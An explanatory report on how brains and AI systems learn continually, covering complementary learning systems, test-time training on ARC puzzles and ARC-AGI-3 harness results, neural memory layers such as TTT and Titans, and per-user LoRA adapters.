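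Experiments on ferrets support him to some extent. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells in the auditory cortex began responding to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000, the team reported that ferrets could use this pathway to see, though less sharply than usual. Similarly, the visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille.

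If Mountcastle is right, someone who discovered the circuit's learning rule might be able to use it for nearly every human skill, as the shared-mechanism view predicts. But nobody has identified such a rule. Cortical areas also differ in the types and density of their cells, and it isn't clear how much these differences matter. Sur's experiments show that auditory cortex can learn to process images, but not whether it learns by exactly the same method as visual cortex.

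His hypothesis is also compatible with complementary learning systems theory, which treats the cortex as one general kind of learner for perception, language, facts and skilled action. H.M. had nearly all of his neocortex and still couldn't form lasting memories of events. Even a complete account of the cortical algorithm would leave out how the hippocampus and the basal ganglia learn.

### Observation, action and a controller

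Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, divide learning differently. They did the work at Meta, and LeCun is one of the pioneers of modern neural networks. They propose three parts, plus a memory for past episodes:

- **System A** learns by observation. Babies of six months can tell monkey faces apart, for example, but by nine months they have specialized in human ones.
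- **System B** learns by action, as when a toddler learns to walk by trial and error.
- **System M** decides when to use each of them, what to pay attention to and what to replay. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error.

System A and System B each help with the other's weaknesses. System A has trouble telling causes from coincidences and can't choose what to observe next. System B can choose, but it needs a huge number of attempts because there are so many possible actions. System A helps System B by describing the world more compactly and predicting what an action will do, and System B helps System A by finding informative things to observe. To imitate someone, a child has to switch between the two repeatedly.

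In current AI, engineers do the job of System M when they choose the data and the order of training. Dupoux and colleagues want the AI to make these decisions itself. They suggest an outer loop, modelled on evolution, that would search for good starting points for Systems A and B and good rules for System M. During a simulated lifetime, A and B would learn, but M would stay fixed. They admit that a fixed System M may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but argue that it could still support learning from instruction.

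The proposal therefore combines several learning systems with a single process that produces all of them. But the systems depend on one another to start learning. B's actions supply A's data, B needs A's descriptions to act sensibly, and M needs reliable signals from both before it can direct them. The outer loop is meant to solve this, but it gets only one data point from each lifetime, so it might need millions of lifetimes. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a tentative blueprint, report no experiments with it, and think fully autonomous learners are "probably decades away".

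### From brains to machines

The argument about overwriting should apply to machines too because it doesn't depend on biology. McClelland and colleagues intend it to cover any learner that adjusts a shared set of numbers after each experience and then discards the experience. An example would be a language model that trained on its conversations in order and deleted each one afterward.

A company can keep exact records, train a copy of the model overnight on a mixture of old and new data, and restore yesterday's version if the result is worse. A brain has no backup and can't stop working for a month of retraining. Brains are therefore good evidence that two connected learning systems can work, but much weaker evidence that a machine needs the same two.

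Today's assistants have in some ways the opposite of H.M.'s condition. He could get better at tracing a star without remembering that he had practiced. A frozen model with saved notes can look up last week's practice but is no better at the task because of it. Engineers have found the fast store fairly easy to build, but they lack a reliable way to turn its contents into lasting skill.

The amnesia results don't rule out a shared bottleneck, either. H.M. had an adult's knowledge before his operation, so his case doesn't show whether the two systems could have developed separately. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They had very poor memory for daily events, yet they learned to speak, read and absorb facts at close to normal levels. That suggests the two systems are more independent than one might expect,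 though nearby parts of the brain may have helped. But Tse's rats needed both a framework of earlier knowledge and a working hippocampus to learn in one trial.

Deciding what is worth learning is a possible bottleneck that appears in both the updated memory theory and the 2026 proposal. The hippocampus seems to do some of this by replaying important events more often, and Dupoux and colleagues assign it to System M. An accounting firm's assistant would have to decide every evening which of the day's corrections reflected a general rule and which reflected only the manager's mood.

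## Training on a new puzzle at the moment of solving it

A language model that uses test-time training can learn a skill in a few minutes, use it once and lose it, unlike H.M., who kept his skill at tracing a star. Researchers developed this method largely on a set of puzzles called ARC, where models learned skills but did not gain lasting memory or personalization.

### A rule hidden in three examples

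The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks it couldn't prepare for. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of colored grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*). The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules need only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. GPT-3 solved none of the public test puzzles.

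Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a model on each puzzle just before it answered. Imagine a puzzle with three examples, in which colored blocks float in the first grid and have fallen to the bottom edge in the second. Their method would go like this:

1. **Hide an answer.** The computer treats the third example as a test and leaves the first two as examples. It does the same with each of the others, which makes three practice puzzles, or six with the examples in both orders.
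2. **Make variants.** It rotates, flips and recolors the practice puzzles to make up to 250 of them. After a quarter turn clockwise, the blocks slide to the left edge instead of falling, but they do so in every example, so the puzzle still makes sense.
3. **Train an adapter.** The model goes through the practice puzzles twice, and only the adapter changes.
4. **Answer several times.** The model solves the real puzzle upright, rotated and flipped. The computer turns the answers back and submits the two most common.
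5. **Start again.** The next puzzle gets a new adapter on top of the original model.

The whole process took about seven minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor. The original model never changes, so it can't forget anything, but it also doesn't retain what was learned from one puzzle for the next.

### What the training added

A model with 8 billion weights solved 18.3% of the 400 public test puzzles without this procedure and 47.1% with it. The 47.1% also includes the benefit of voting, so training may not account for the whole increase. With a stronger model from another team, the method reached 53.0%, compared with an average of 60.2% for people.

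Akyürek and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a smaller model and 80 of the puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No training on the puzzle | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No rotated, flipped or recolored variants | 13 |
| Each pair on its own, without the other examples in view | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| No training on the answers to the accompanying examples | 26 |

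The fourth row suggests that much of the benefit came from improving the model's in-context learning. Training on isolated pairs gave the model no practice at working out a rule from several examples.

The fifth row shows that training on one puzzle didn't help with the next. All ARC puzzles look alike to the model, so training on many at once can pull the same weights in conflicting directions. Training on one task can help with another on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly verbal reasoning problems. Training on ten examples of each task raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%, and sharing one adapter across the tasks raised it further. For instance, practice at putting five objects in order helped with ordering three. But training lowered the score on evaluating logical expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%.

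It is debatable how new these skills were. The model had trained on many artificial puzzles before it saw any test puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as recombining building blocks that the model already has. But those blocks weren't enough by themselves, since in 2024 no language model that predicted the answer grid directly with fixed weights scored above 11% on ARC.

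### The prize entries of 2024 and 2025

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered over a million dollars in prizes in 2024, and the best score on ARC's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. MindsAI achieved that score. It had pioneered test-time training on ARC in 2023 but kept its method private. The ARChitects won first prize with a score of 53.5%, using published code that also trained on each puzzle. Entrants had twelve hours on one modest processor to solve 100 puzzles.

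Another approach worked without changing the weights. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He scored 43% on a different hidden set, using far more computing power. The two approaches tended to solve different puzzles, so combining them helped.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, followed in 2025. The previous year's methods scored only in the low single digits on it, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that the winning team, NVARC, reached 24%. NVARC combined training on each puzzle with extensive preparation, which included more than 100,000 artificial puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

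Two other entries solved some of these puzzles with networks that had no pretraining. CompressARC starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes to find the most compact description of it. The Tiny Recursive Model improves a draft answer in up to 16 rounds.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
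| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | $0.03 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% | $0.05 |
| NVARC | 4 billion | – | 24% | $0.20 |

The costs of the two small systems come from *ARCANA* (2026), a later paper on ARC-AGI-2. Research on small open systems has continued, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports an average of 31.7% for NVARC's model after further training.

All these scores are now out of date. In a comparison by Akyürek and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, solved 82.8% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by late 2025, and 54%, at a cost of $31 per puzzle, when extra software had it refine its answers repeatedly. These models reason at length with their weights fixed, so training on each puzzle is one way to gain the skill but isn't required.

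Some of that success may come from preparation. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet and Knoop's foundation suspects that leading models have trained on so many similar puzzles that they hardly need to adapt. Gemini 3, for example, called the digit 3 green, which matches ARC's color code, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. If so, developers taught models to solve ARC puzzles before release, as Patel describes them doing with spreadsheet skills.

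### One model, two scores

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to prepare for because it consists of small video games. The player sees a grid, presses a few keys or clicks on a cell, and gets no instructions, so it must discover both the goal and how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)², up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

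By September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that runs a model and controls what input it receives. In the standard harness, Astra chose which written notes to carry forward during a game. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it got long.

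| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights didn't change during either run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that both runs used the same weights, and that OpenAI's features are available to any developer. Both harnesses affect only the input the model has when it chooses a move, so Astra learned each game in context.

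The most likely explanation for the gap is that Astra could solve the games under either harness but kept losing part of its work under the standard one. More reasoning helped a lot under the standard harness, perhaps because Astra needed it to reconstruct what it had lost. With OpenAI's features, extra reasoning made almost no difference. On the games Astra solved both ways, OpenAI's features also cut its token use by 49%.

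OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same diagnosis in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then in use discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest text once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old text instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize itself ran the later comparison with Astra. Neither experiment shows how much each of the two features contributed.

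Memory handling can't explain everything, since Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games under the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The harness also has to be general for the result to mean much. In an early test with a harness that researchers had built around three of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts features such as OpenAI's because the company didn't develop them for this test and anyone can use them.

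The older puzzles showed that a model can acquire a skill without any lasting memory. In a longer task like ARC-AGI-3, learning and memory are harder to separate, because a player that forgets level two can't build on it in level five. Memory is therefore a partial bottleneck for skill acquisition, though better record-keeping reduced it considerably. That memory lasted for only one game, much less time than an accounting firm would need.

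### Problems that nobody has solved yet

ARC puzzles suit test-time training unusually well because they come with solved examples to practise on. An accounting firm has similar examples for sorting receipts, since someone has already assigned last year's to the right accounts, but it has none for judging whether a client's explanation sounds honest.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) extends the method to research problems whose best answer is unknown. A model proposes solutions to a single problem, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the model's weights to produce better ones. With an openly available model, this approach beat the best previous results on almost every problem attempted. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the computation needed by training only a small model that suggests changes of strategy, while a much larger one writes the full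 solutions. One of its problems is to pack irregular shapes tightly, and the solutions are programs that can be run and scored automatically.

These problems are more open-ended than ARC, but they still need an automatic way to judge solutions. The model also trains on only one problem at a time. That matters less here, because a researcher who gets a better packing program can keep it and no longer needs the adapted weights.

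### Keeping the adapter

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) test what happens when a system keeps what it has learned. Over 200 rounds, the system is given puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the system can't reuse an old answer. Wrong answers and requests for examples use up a budget. Afterwards, the system is given new grids with the same 25 rules, and then 100 puzzles with rules it has not seen. Lenton and colleagues measure how much less of the budget it uses than the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

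They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, several ways to keep its experience:

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| A trained adapter | 57% | 29% |

The savings from notes were too small to distinguish from zero, as were the savings from programs on unfamiliar rules. Notes from a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 34% on familiar rules when both models had expert instructions, but nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. Only the adapter helped with both familiar and unfamiliar rules, which is some evidence that changing the weights can transfer a skill to new cases where notes don't.

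This is compatible with Akyürek and colleagues' finding that a shared adapter did worse than separate ones, because their adapter learned to produce finished grids, and different rules require different grids. The adapter in *Continual-ARC* learned to imitate GLM's way of working, which included writing a program and checking it against the examples, and that can help with any rule.

Part of the gain came from Qwen learning to use its software tools. Before training, it used them so badly that it solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up without tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had learned more than how to use the tools. Training on 50 rules instead of 25 increased the saving on unfamiliar puzzles to 40%, but training on 100 brought no further improvement.

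Qwen also copied a stronger model, which was given expert instructions that Qwen didn't get. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, but neither worked in their first attempts. A company that wanted its best model to keep learning this way would have no stronger model for it to copy.

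## Neural memories that learn while the model reads

The ARC systems trained an adapter on worked puzzles before they answered. Other researchers have built the training into the network, so some of its weights change every few words as it reads. A model that could learn a client's files this way might not need a huge context window or a separate round of training.

### Storing every token or compressing the text

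A standard language model uses attention, which compares each new token with the keys saved for every earlier one. No token gets lost, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. At the 100,000th token, the model has to make 100,000 comparisons.

A recurrent network, an older design that has come back into use, keeps a state of fixed size instead. It updates the state after each token and then discards the token, so processing the 100,000th token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But the state has to summarize all the earlier tokens, and a long text can exceed its capacity. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs on books. A transformer, which uses attention, kept getting better at predicting the next token throughout 32,000 tokens of text, while Mamba, a modern recurrent network, stopped improving after 16,000.

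They reasoned that ordinary training already compresses text well, since a language model's weights capture many of the patterns in a huge collection of documents. So they made the state a small network and updated it by training. They call this a test-time training layer, or TTT layer. For each token, it has the loss

ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²

and it updates the small network with

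W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

- x_t is the list of numbers that represents token t when it reaches the layer.
- W_t stands for the small network's weights after token t, and f(·; W) for its output with weights W.
- θ_K and θ_V are tables of numbers that turn x_t into a key and a value.
- ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the network's output and the value.
- ∇ℓ is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes.
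- η is the step size.

The small network therefore learns to produce the value when it receives the key. To use what the network has learned, the layer turns the current token into a query with a third table, θ_Q, and outputs f(θ_Q x_t; W_t).

The three tables stay fixed while the model reads. The model's original training, like the outer loop in meta-learning, sets them so that what the small network learns helps predict the next token.

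### Overwriting a single weight

Suppose the small network has only one weight, w, and its output is w times the key. To keep the numbers simple, halve the loss, which makes it (wk − v)²/2 for a key k and a value v. The update is then

w ← w − η(wk − v)k

Let w start at 0 and η be 0.5. The layer sees key 1 with value 2 twice, and then the same key with value 0:

| Token | Value | Weight before | Error (wk − v) | Weight after |
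|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Third | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

After the third token, key 1 produces 0.75, which matches neither the old value nor the new one because the memory has only partly replaced the old association.

This trade-off between stability and plasticity also appears when developers retrain a whole model, but here it happens inside one layer within three tokens. For key 1, the update has the same form as the rule McClelland and colleagues used to estimate how often birds fly, and the step size has the same effect. With a step size of 1, the layer would keep only the latest value, while with 0.1 the weight would reach only 0.38 after two tokens.

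Attention would store all three pairs. If the keys were identical, it would return the average of the values, 1.33, but still keep the entries separate. Models usually also record each token's position, which helps them find the latest value.

Larger memories reduce the conflict when the keys differ. For example, a network with two weights, (2, 0), returns 2 for the key (1, 0). Learning the value 0 for the key (0, 1) changes nothing, because the network already returns 0. But if the new key is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the old one, the network returns 1.2 instead of 0. An update with η = 0.5 changes the weights to (1.64, −0.48), and the old key then returns 1.64 instead of 2. A simple memory of this kind can hold only as many keys that don't overlap at all as each key has numbers, so some overlap is inevitable in a long text.

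### First results with TTT layers

Sun and colleagues tried two versions of the small network, a linear one like the example and one with two layers. They trained language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and Mamba trained with the same amount of computation. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the linear version did about as well as the other two models. At 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, both versions beat Mamba, and like the transformer they kept improving as the text got longer.

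They also tested how often the layer should recalculate its gradients. Recalculating every 16 tokens, instead of working out every gradient from the starting weights, lowered a small model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 14.05 to 12.35, because the layer could build on what it had just learned. This was the largest gain from any of their design choices.

The linear version took 0.27 seconds per training step on short texts, compared with 0.30 for the transformer. The two-layer version used long texts better but ran slowly because it had to move a lot of data in and out of memory.

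### Titans and the value of surprise

*Titans*, by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google Research (2025), added better control over what such a memory keeps. Two of the three researchers later developed the sleep method. *Titans* treats the gradient as a measure of surprise, since a token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient. In the one-weight example, the first token changes the weight by 1, and the second, less surprising token changes it by only 0.5.

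This rule alone can miss something important that comes just after a surprise. If a client writes that the tax office has opened an investigation, the dates and names that follow may look routine, but the firm's assistant should still remember them. Titans therefore uses momentum, which carries some of the last change over to the next token. It also has a forgetting gate. With W and η as before, its update is

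S_t = β_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_{t−1} + S_t

where S_t is the accumulated surprise, β_t sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and α_t sets how much of the memory to erase, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The model works out β_t, η_t and α_t from each token, using rules it learned in its original training.

At the third token of the example, choosing α = 0.5 and β = 0 would bring the weight from 1.5 down to 0, the new value, and remove the conflict. But the gate shrinks every weight in the memory, so it also weakens unrelated associations. The model has to learn when removing a conflict justifies that loss.

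Behrouz and colleagues combined this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text in three ways. In the first, the model looks up relevant material in the memory and adds it to the text that attention processes. In the second, memory and attention run in parallel, and a gate mixes their outputs. In the third, the memory processes the text first and passes the result to attention. The first did best on long texts, while the third was the fastest to train.

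Their models had 170 to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the first two designs averaged 52.5% on tests of common-sense reasoning, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival combining recurrence with attention. The differences were much larger when the models had to find one piece of information, the "needle", hidden in a long distracting text. With 16,000 tokens and the hardest kind of needle, the first design found it 95.2% of the time and the memory without attention found it 80.6% of the time. Mamba 2, DeltaNet (another recurrent network) and the earlier TTT layers scored zero.

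Removing the forgetting gate lowered the memory's accuracy on a harder long-text test from 92.7% to 85.6%, so erasing some information helped it retain the rest. The researchers report that Titans could handle more than 2 million tokens, and that a small version beat GPT-4 at reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. That comparison favors Titans, because they trained it for the task and don't say GPT-4 was.

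### An attempt to reproduce Titans

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tried to rebuild the system in *Titans Revisited*. Google's researchers had not released their code, so the three had to guess several details, such as how many layers the system's attention used. Their models were small and read text in pieces of about 32 to 128 tokens.

The memory helped, but Titans didn't always beat older designs. On a test of predicting which film a person would watch next, adding the memory raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, while an established system scored 0.45. On a test of filling in missing words from news articles, the memory raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.5%, about the same as a conventional network. Scores this low are weak evidence of how a large model would perform.

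Di Nepi and colleagues also tested continual learning more directly. They trained the system on 30% of the news articles, then froze everything except the memory, which kept learning from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further passes it slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen parts could no longer make good use of a memory that kept changing. If so, a lasting memory would need the rest of the network to adapt too, which would bring back the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

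### Parts that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious of these proposals in *Nested Learning*. They point out that a transformer's attention takes in every new token, while its feedforward layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, never change after release. Their model, Hope, has parts that update at rates between these two extremes.

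Hope passes each token through a chain of feedforward blocks. A block with the interval C collects its gradients for C tokens and then makes one update:

θ ← θ − (sum of η_t ∇L(θ; x_t) over the last C tokens)

Here θ is the block's weights and L is the loss on the task, such as predicting the next token. If three blocks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, for example, the first changes a hundred times for each time the last changes. A modified version of Titans comes before the chain. The tables that produce keys and values, which stay fixed in the original Titans, also change in Hope as the model reads, and the memory generates some of its own training targets.

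The slow blocks are supposed to protect against forgetting. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back through the fast block's starting values for its next round of learning. This resembles how the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly, but with more than two speeds. It also softens the hard boundary between context and weights, which Lampinen thought might have to be abandoned. But a slow block also has a limited number of weights, so it may only postpone the overwriting.

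Behrouz and colleagues tested the idea on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. They set the models' existing feedforward blocks to update at different speeds and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts into a growing list of categories: 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of banking query, or 70 topics from Wikipedia. This is class-incremental learning, the setting in which elastic weight consolidation failed on handwritten digits. On all three tasks, Hope was more accurate than the original Llama design with examples in its context window, elastic weight consolidation, and a method that used an external learner.

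These results are closer to continual learning than those from any test of long documents, although sorting banking queries is a narrow skill. The researchers argue that Hope should also be fast, because only a few of its blocks are due for an update at any moment and it can process the tokens between updates in parallel.

*Nested Learning* also describes in-context learning, pretraining and even the procedures that adjust the weights as one process running at different speeds. On this view, pretraining is in-context learning with an enormous context. This is a broad version of the shared-mechanism claim, but even if one description fits all these kinds of learning, progress on one may not bring progress on the others. The paper's model, Hope, still needs different parts for fast and lasting learning, and someone has to choose how quickly each part updates.

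### Training the whole model on what it reads

The memories in TTT layers, Titans and the part of Hope based on Titans learn from an artificial task, matching keys to values. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, drop that task and train the network only on predicting the next token, as in its original training.

They explain the idea with a transformer without attention, which can see only the current token. If it trains on each token as it reads, its weights store information about earlier ones. This hardly helped a network trained in the ordinary way. They then added an outer loop that chose starting weights by how well the network would predict after such updates, and the network did almost as well as one with full attention over 128 tokens.

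The complete system keeps attention, but only over the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one training step that updates feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of the affected blocks has a second feedforward layer that stays frozen to preserve knowledge from earlier training. In a model with 24 blocks, updating three wasn't enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts, but updating six was, and updating twelve did no better.

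The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights, the largest on 164 billion tokens. They compared their method with full attention, two forms of attention that use less computation, two modern recurrent networks and an improved TTT layer. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, their method predicted the text slightly better than full attention at every length, while the recurrent networks did worse relative to full attention as the text got longer. Their method also processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

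Training is the slow part. On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most training, it took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. Tandon and colleagues think developers could avoid most of the extra time by starting from an ordinary pretrained model, but the team hasn't tried this.

Part of the method's advantage over full attention is also present before the first update, so it can't come from what the model learns from the text. Most of the advantage appears early in a document. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model that can update its weights later can start with ones that suit the opening, whereas fixed weights have to suit everything that might follow.

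### The gist without the details

A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at recalling it. Tandon and colleagues gave their 3-billion-weight models a needle test with a simple pass key as the hidden item. The last column below shows how much of the text fits within the model's 8,000-token attention window.

| Length of text | Full attention | End-to-end training | Share of text still in view |
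|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6% |

The last two columns are almost the same. The model apparently found the needle when its attention could still reach it and almost never otherwise, so the weight updates preserved almost nothing of it. A model with the same limited attention and no updates scored about as well.

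Tandon and colleagues accept this. Their method compresses the text, and compression drops details like a pass key unrelated to the text around it. The model presumably keeps more general features, such as the subject, the style and recurring words. An assistant built this way might learn how a client's reports usually read and still lose last week's invoice number. Written notes are better at keeping exact details, so the two could work well together.

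Tandon and colleagues' improved TTT layer, which they say is built similarly to Titans, found the pass key only 43% of the time at 16,000 tokens and 1% at 128,000. These results are hard to reconcile with the high needle scores for Titans. They don't refute those scores, because the layer lacks Titans' forgetting gate and momentum, and the two teams trained their models differently. But they make an independent test of Titans at this size more important.

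Predicting the text of books also doesn't show that a model has acquired a skill. Someone who has read half a novel can guess the next sentence better than someone who hasn't, but isn't necessarily better at writing novels.

### After the document ends

These systems normally lose what they learned from a text once it ends. *Nested Learning* states that knowledge from test-time training "does not persist once the current context is removed", and so counts it as a form of in-context learning. Tandon and colleagues also reset the weights between documents. They left documents shorter than 8,000 tokens out of the first stage of training partly because these resets would have slowed it down.

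The reset is optional, though. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot adapted to video from its own camera and improved much more when researchers let the changes accumulate. Related designs are also spreading. For example, *Decision Titan* (2026) applies this kind of memory to reinforcement learning from recorded experience.

The simplest forms have already reached larger models. Sun and colleagues show that DeltaNet is nearly the same as their linear layer with an update after every token, so it is closely related to the one-weight example. According to Tandon and colleagues, the language model Kimi Linear is a large-scale test of a version of DeltaNet with a forgetting gate. This is good evidence that such a memory can work in a large network, but Kimi Linear uses it to process text more efficiently, not to learn from one session to the next.

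The learned state would be easy to save. For a model with 760 million weights, the part that Tandon and colleagues update contains 88 million numbers, or about 176 MB at two bytes each, regardless of the text's length. An accounting firm could store that overnight and reload it in the morning. It is less clear whether the learned information would survive a month of use. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 tokens a day, 20 working days would add about 2,000 updates, while the longest texts in Tandon and colleagues' experiments involved 128.

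## Adapting a model's weights to one user or one body of text

Neural memories usually reset when a document ends, but a company can save an adapter indefinitely and reattach it to the frozen model whenever the same user or subject comes up.

### The size of an adapter

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, leaves each matrix as it is and trains two much smaller ones beside it. If x is the incoming list, the output becomes

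W₀x + BAx

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, and A and B are the small ones. Suppose the lists have 4,096 numbers and the adapter has a rank of 8. A condenses the 4,096 numbers into eight, and B turns those eight back into 4,096. At each place in the network, the adapter can therefore respond to only eight features of its input.

W₀ has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A and B together have

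8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

which is 256 times fewer. If a developer adapts two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the whole adapter has about 4.2 million numbers. At two bytes each, that makes 8.4 MB for one user and 8.4 TB for a million users. A million full copies of a model with 7 billion weights would take 14,000 TB.

Training each adapter on the little that one user has written is therefore a bigger obstacle to giving everyone a personal model than storing the adapters is.

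### One adapter per user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Tan, Zeng and colleagues tried this on LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past writing and choices. They first trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to do each task in general, then trained a separate adapter on each test user's history. For each of seven tasks, they tested the method on the 100 users with the longest histories, which averaged 56 items for film tags and 960 for product ratings.

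The simpler method is to search a user's history for the items most like the current question and put them in the prompt. This table compares the two:

| Task | No personalization | Four past items in the prompt | Adapter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a researcher's citation (accuracy) | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Categorizing news (accuracy) | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
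| Tagging films (accuracy) | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Writing headlines (word overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Writing titles for papers (word overlap) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (word overlap) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The prompt did better than the adapter on five of the seven tasks, though some of the differences were tiny. On citations, for example, the prompt got 85 of 123 questions right and the adapter got 84. Using both gave the best score on every task except product ratings.

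When the prompt contained two past items instead of four, adding an adapter left the scores for product ratings and headlines unchanged and slightly lowered the score for tweets. A written profile of the user in the prompt could beat an adapter, scoring 75.6% on citations without any user-specific training.

The adapter was more useful when the user's history contained nothing close to the question. Tan and colleagues removed the most relevant items and repeated the citation test. With one retrieved item in the prompt, accuracy fell to 62.6%, worse than with no personalization, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. Their film example suggests why. One user often chose the tag "based on a book", and the adapter learned this habit, while the search returned a few films that suggested the wrong tag.

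They used a standard keyword search, so their results probably understate what a prompt can do. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the search method and improved on an unpersonalized model by an average of 15.3% across the LaMP tasks.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

A forty-person accounting firm has much less data than a user with 960 product reviews. One remedy is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It learns from many users to turn a description of a person into an adapter, and can then produce an adapter for a new user without further training.

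In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a hypernetwork called Profile-to-PEFT. It converts a summary of the user and a few relevant past items into a list of numbers, then calculates an adapter for each part of the model. They trained it by attaching its adapters to a frozen 7-billion-weight model and measuring how well the adapted model predicted what the users did next.

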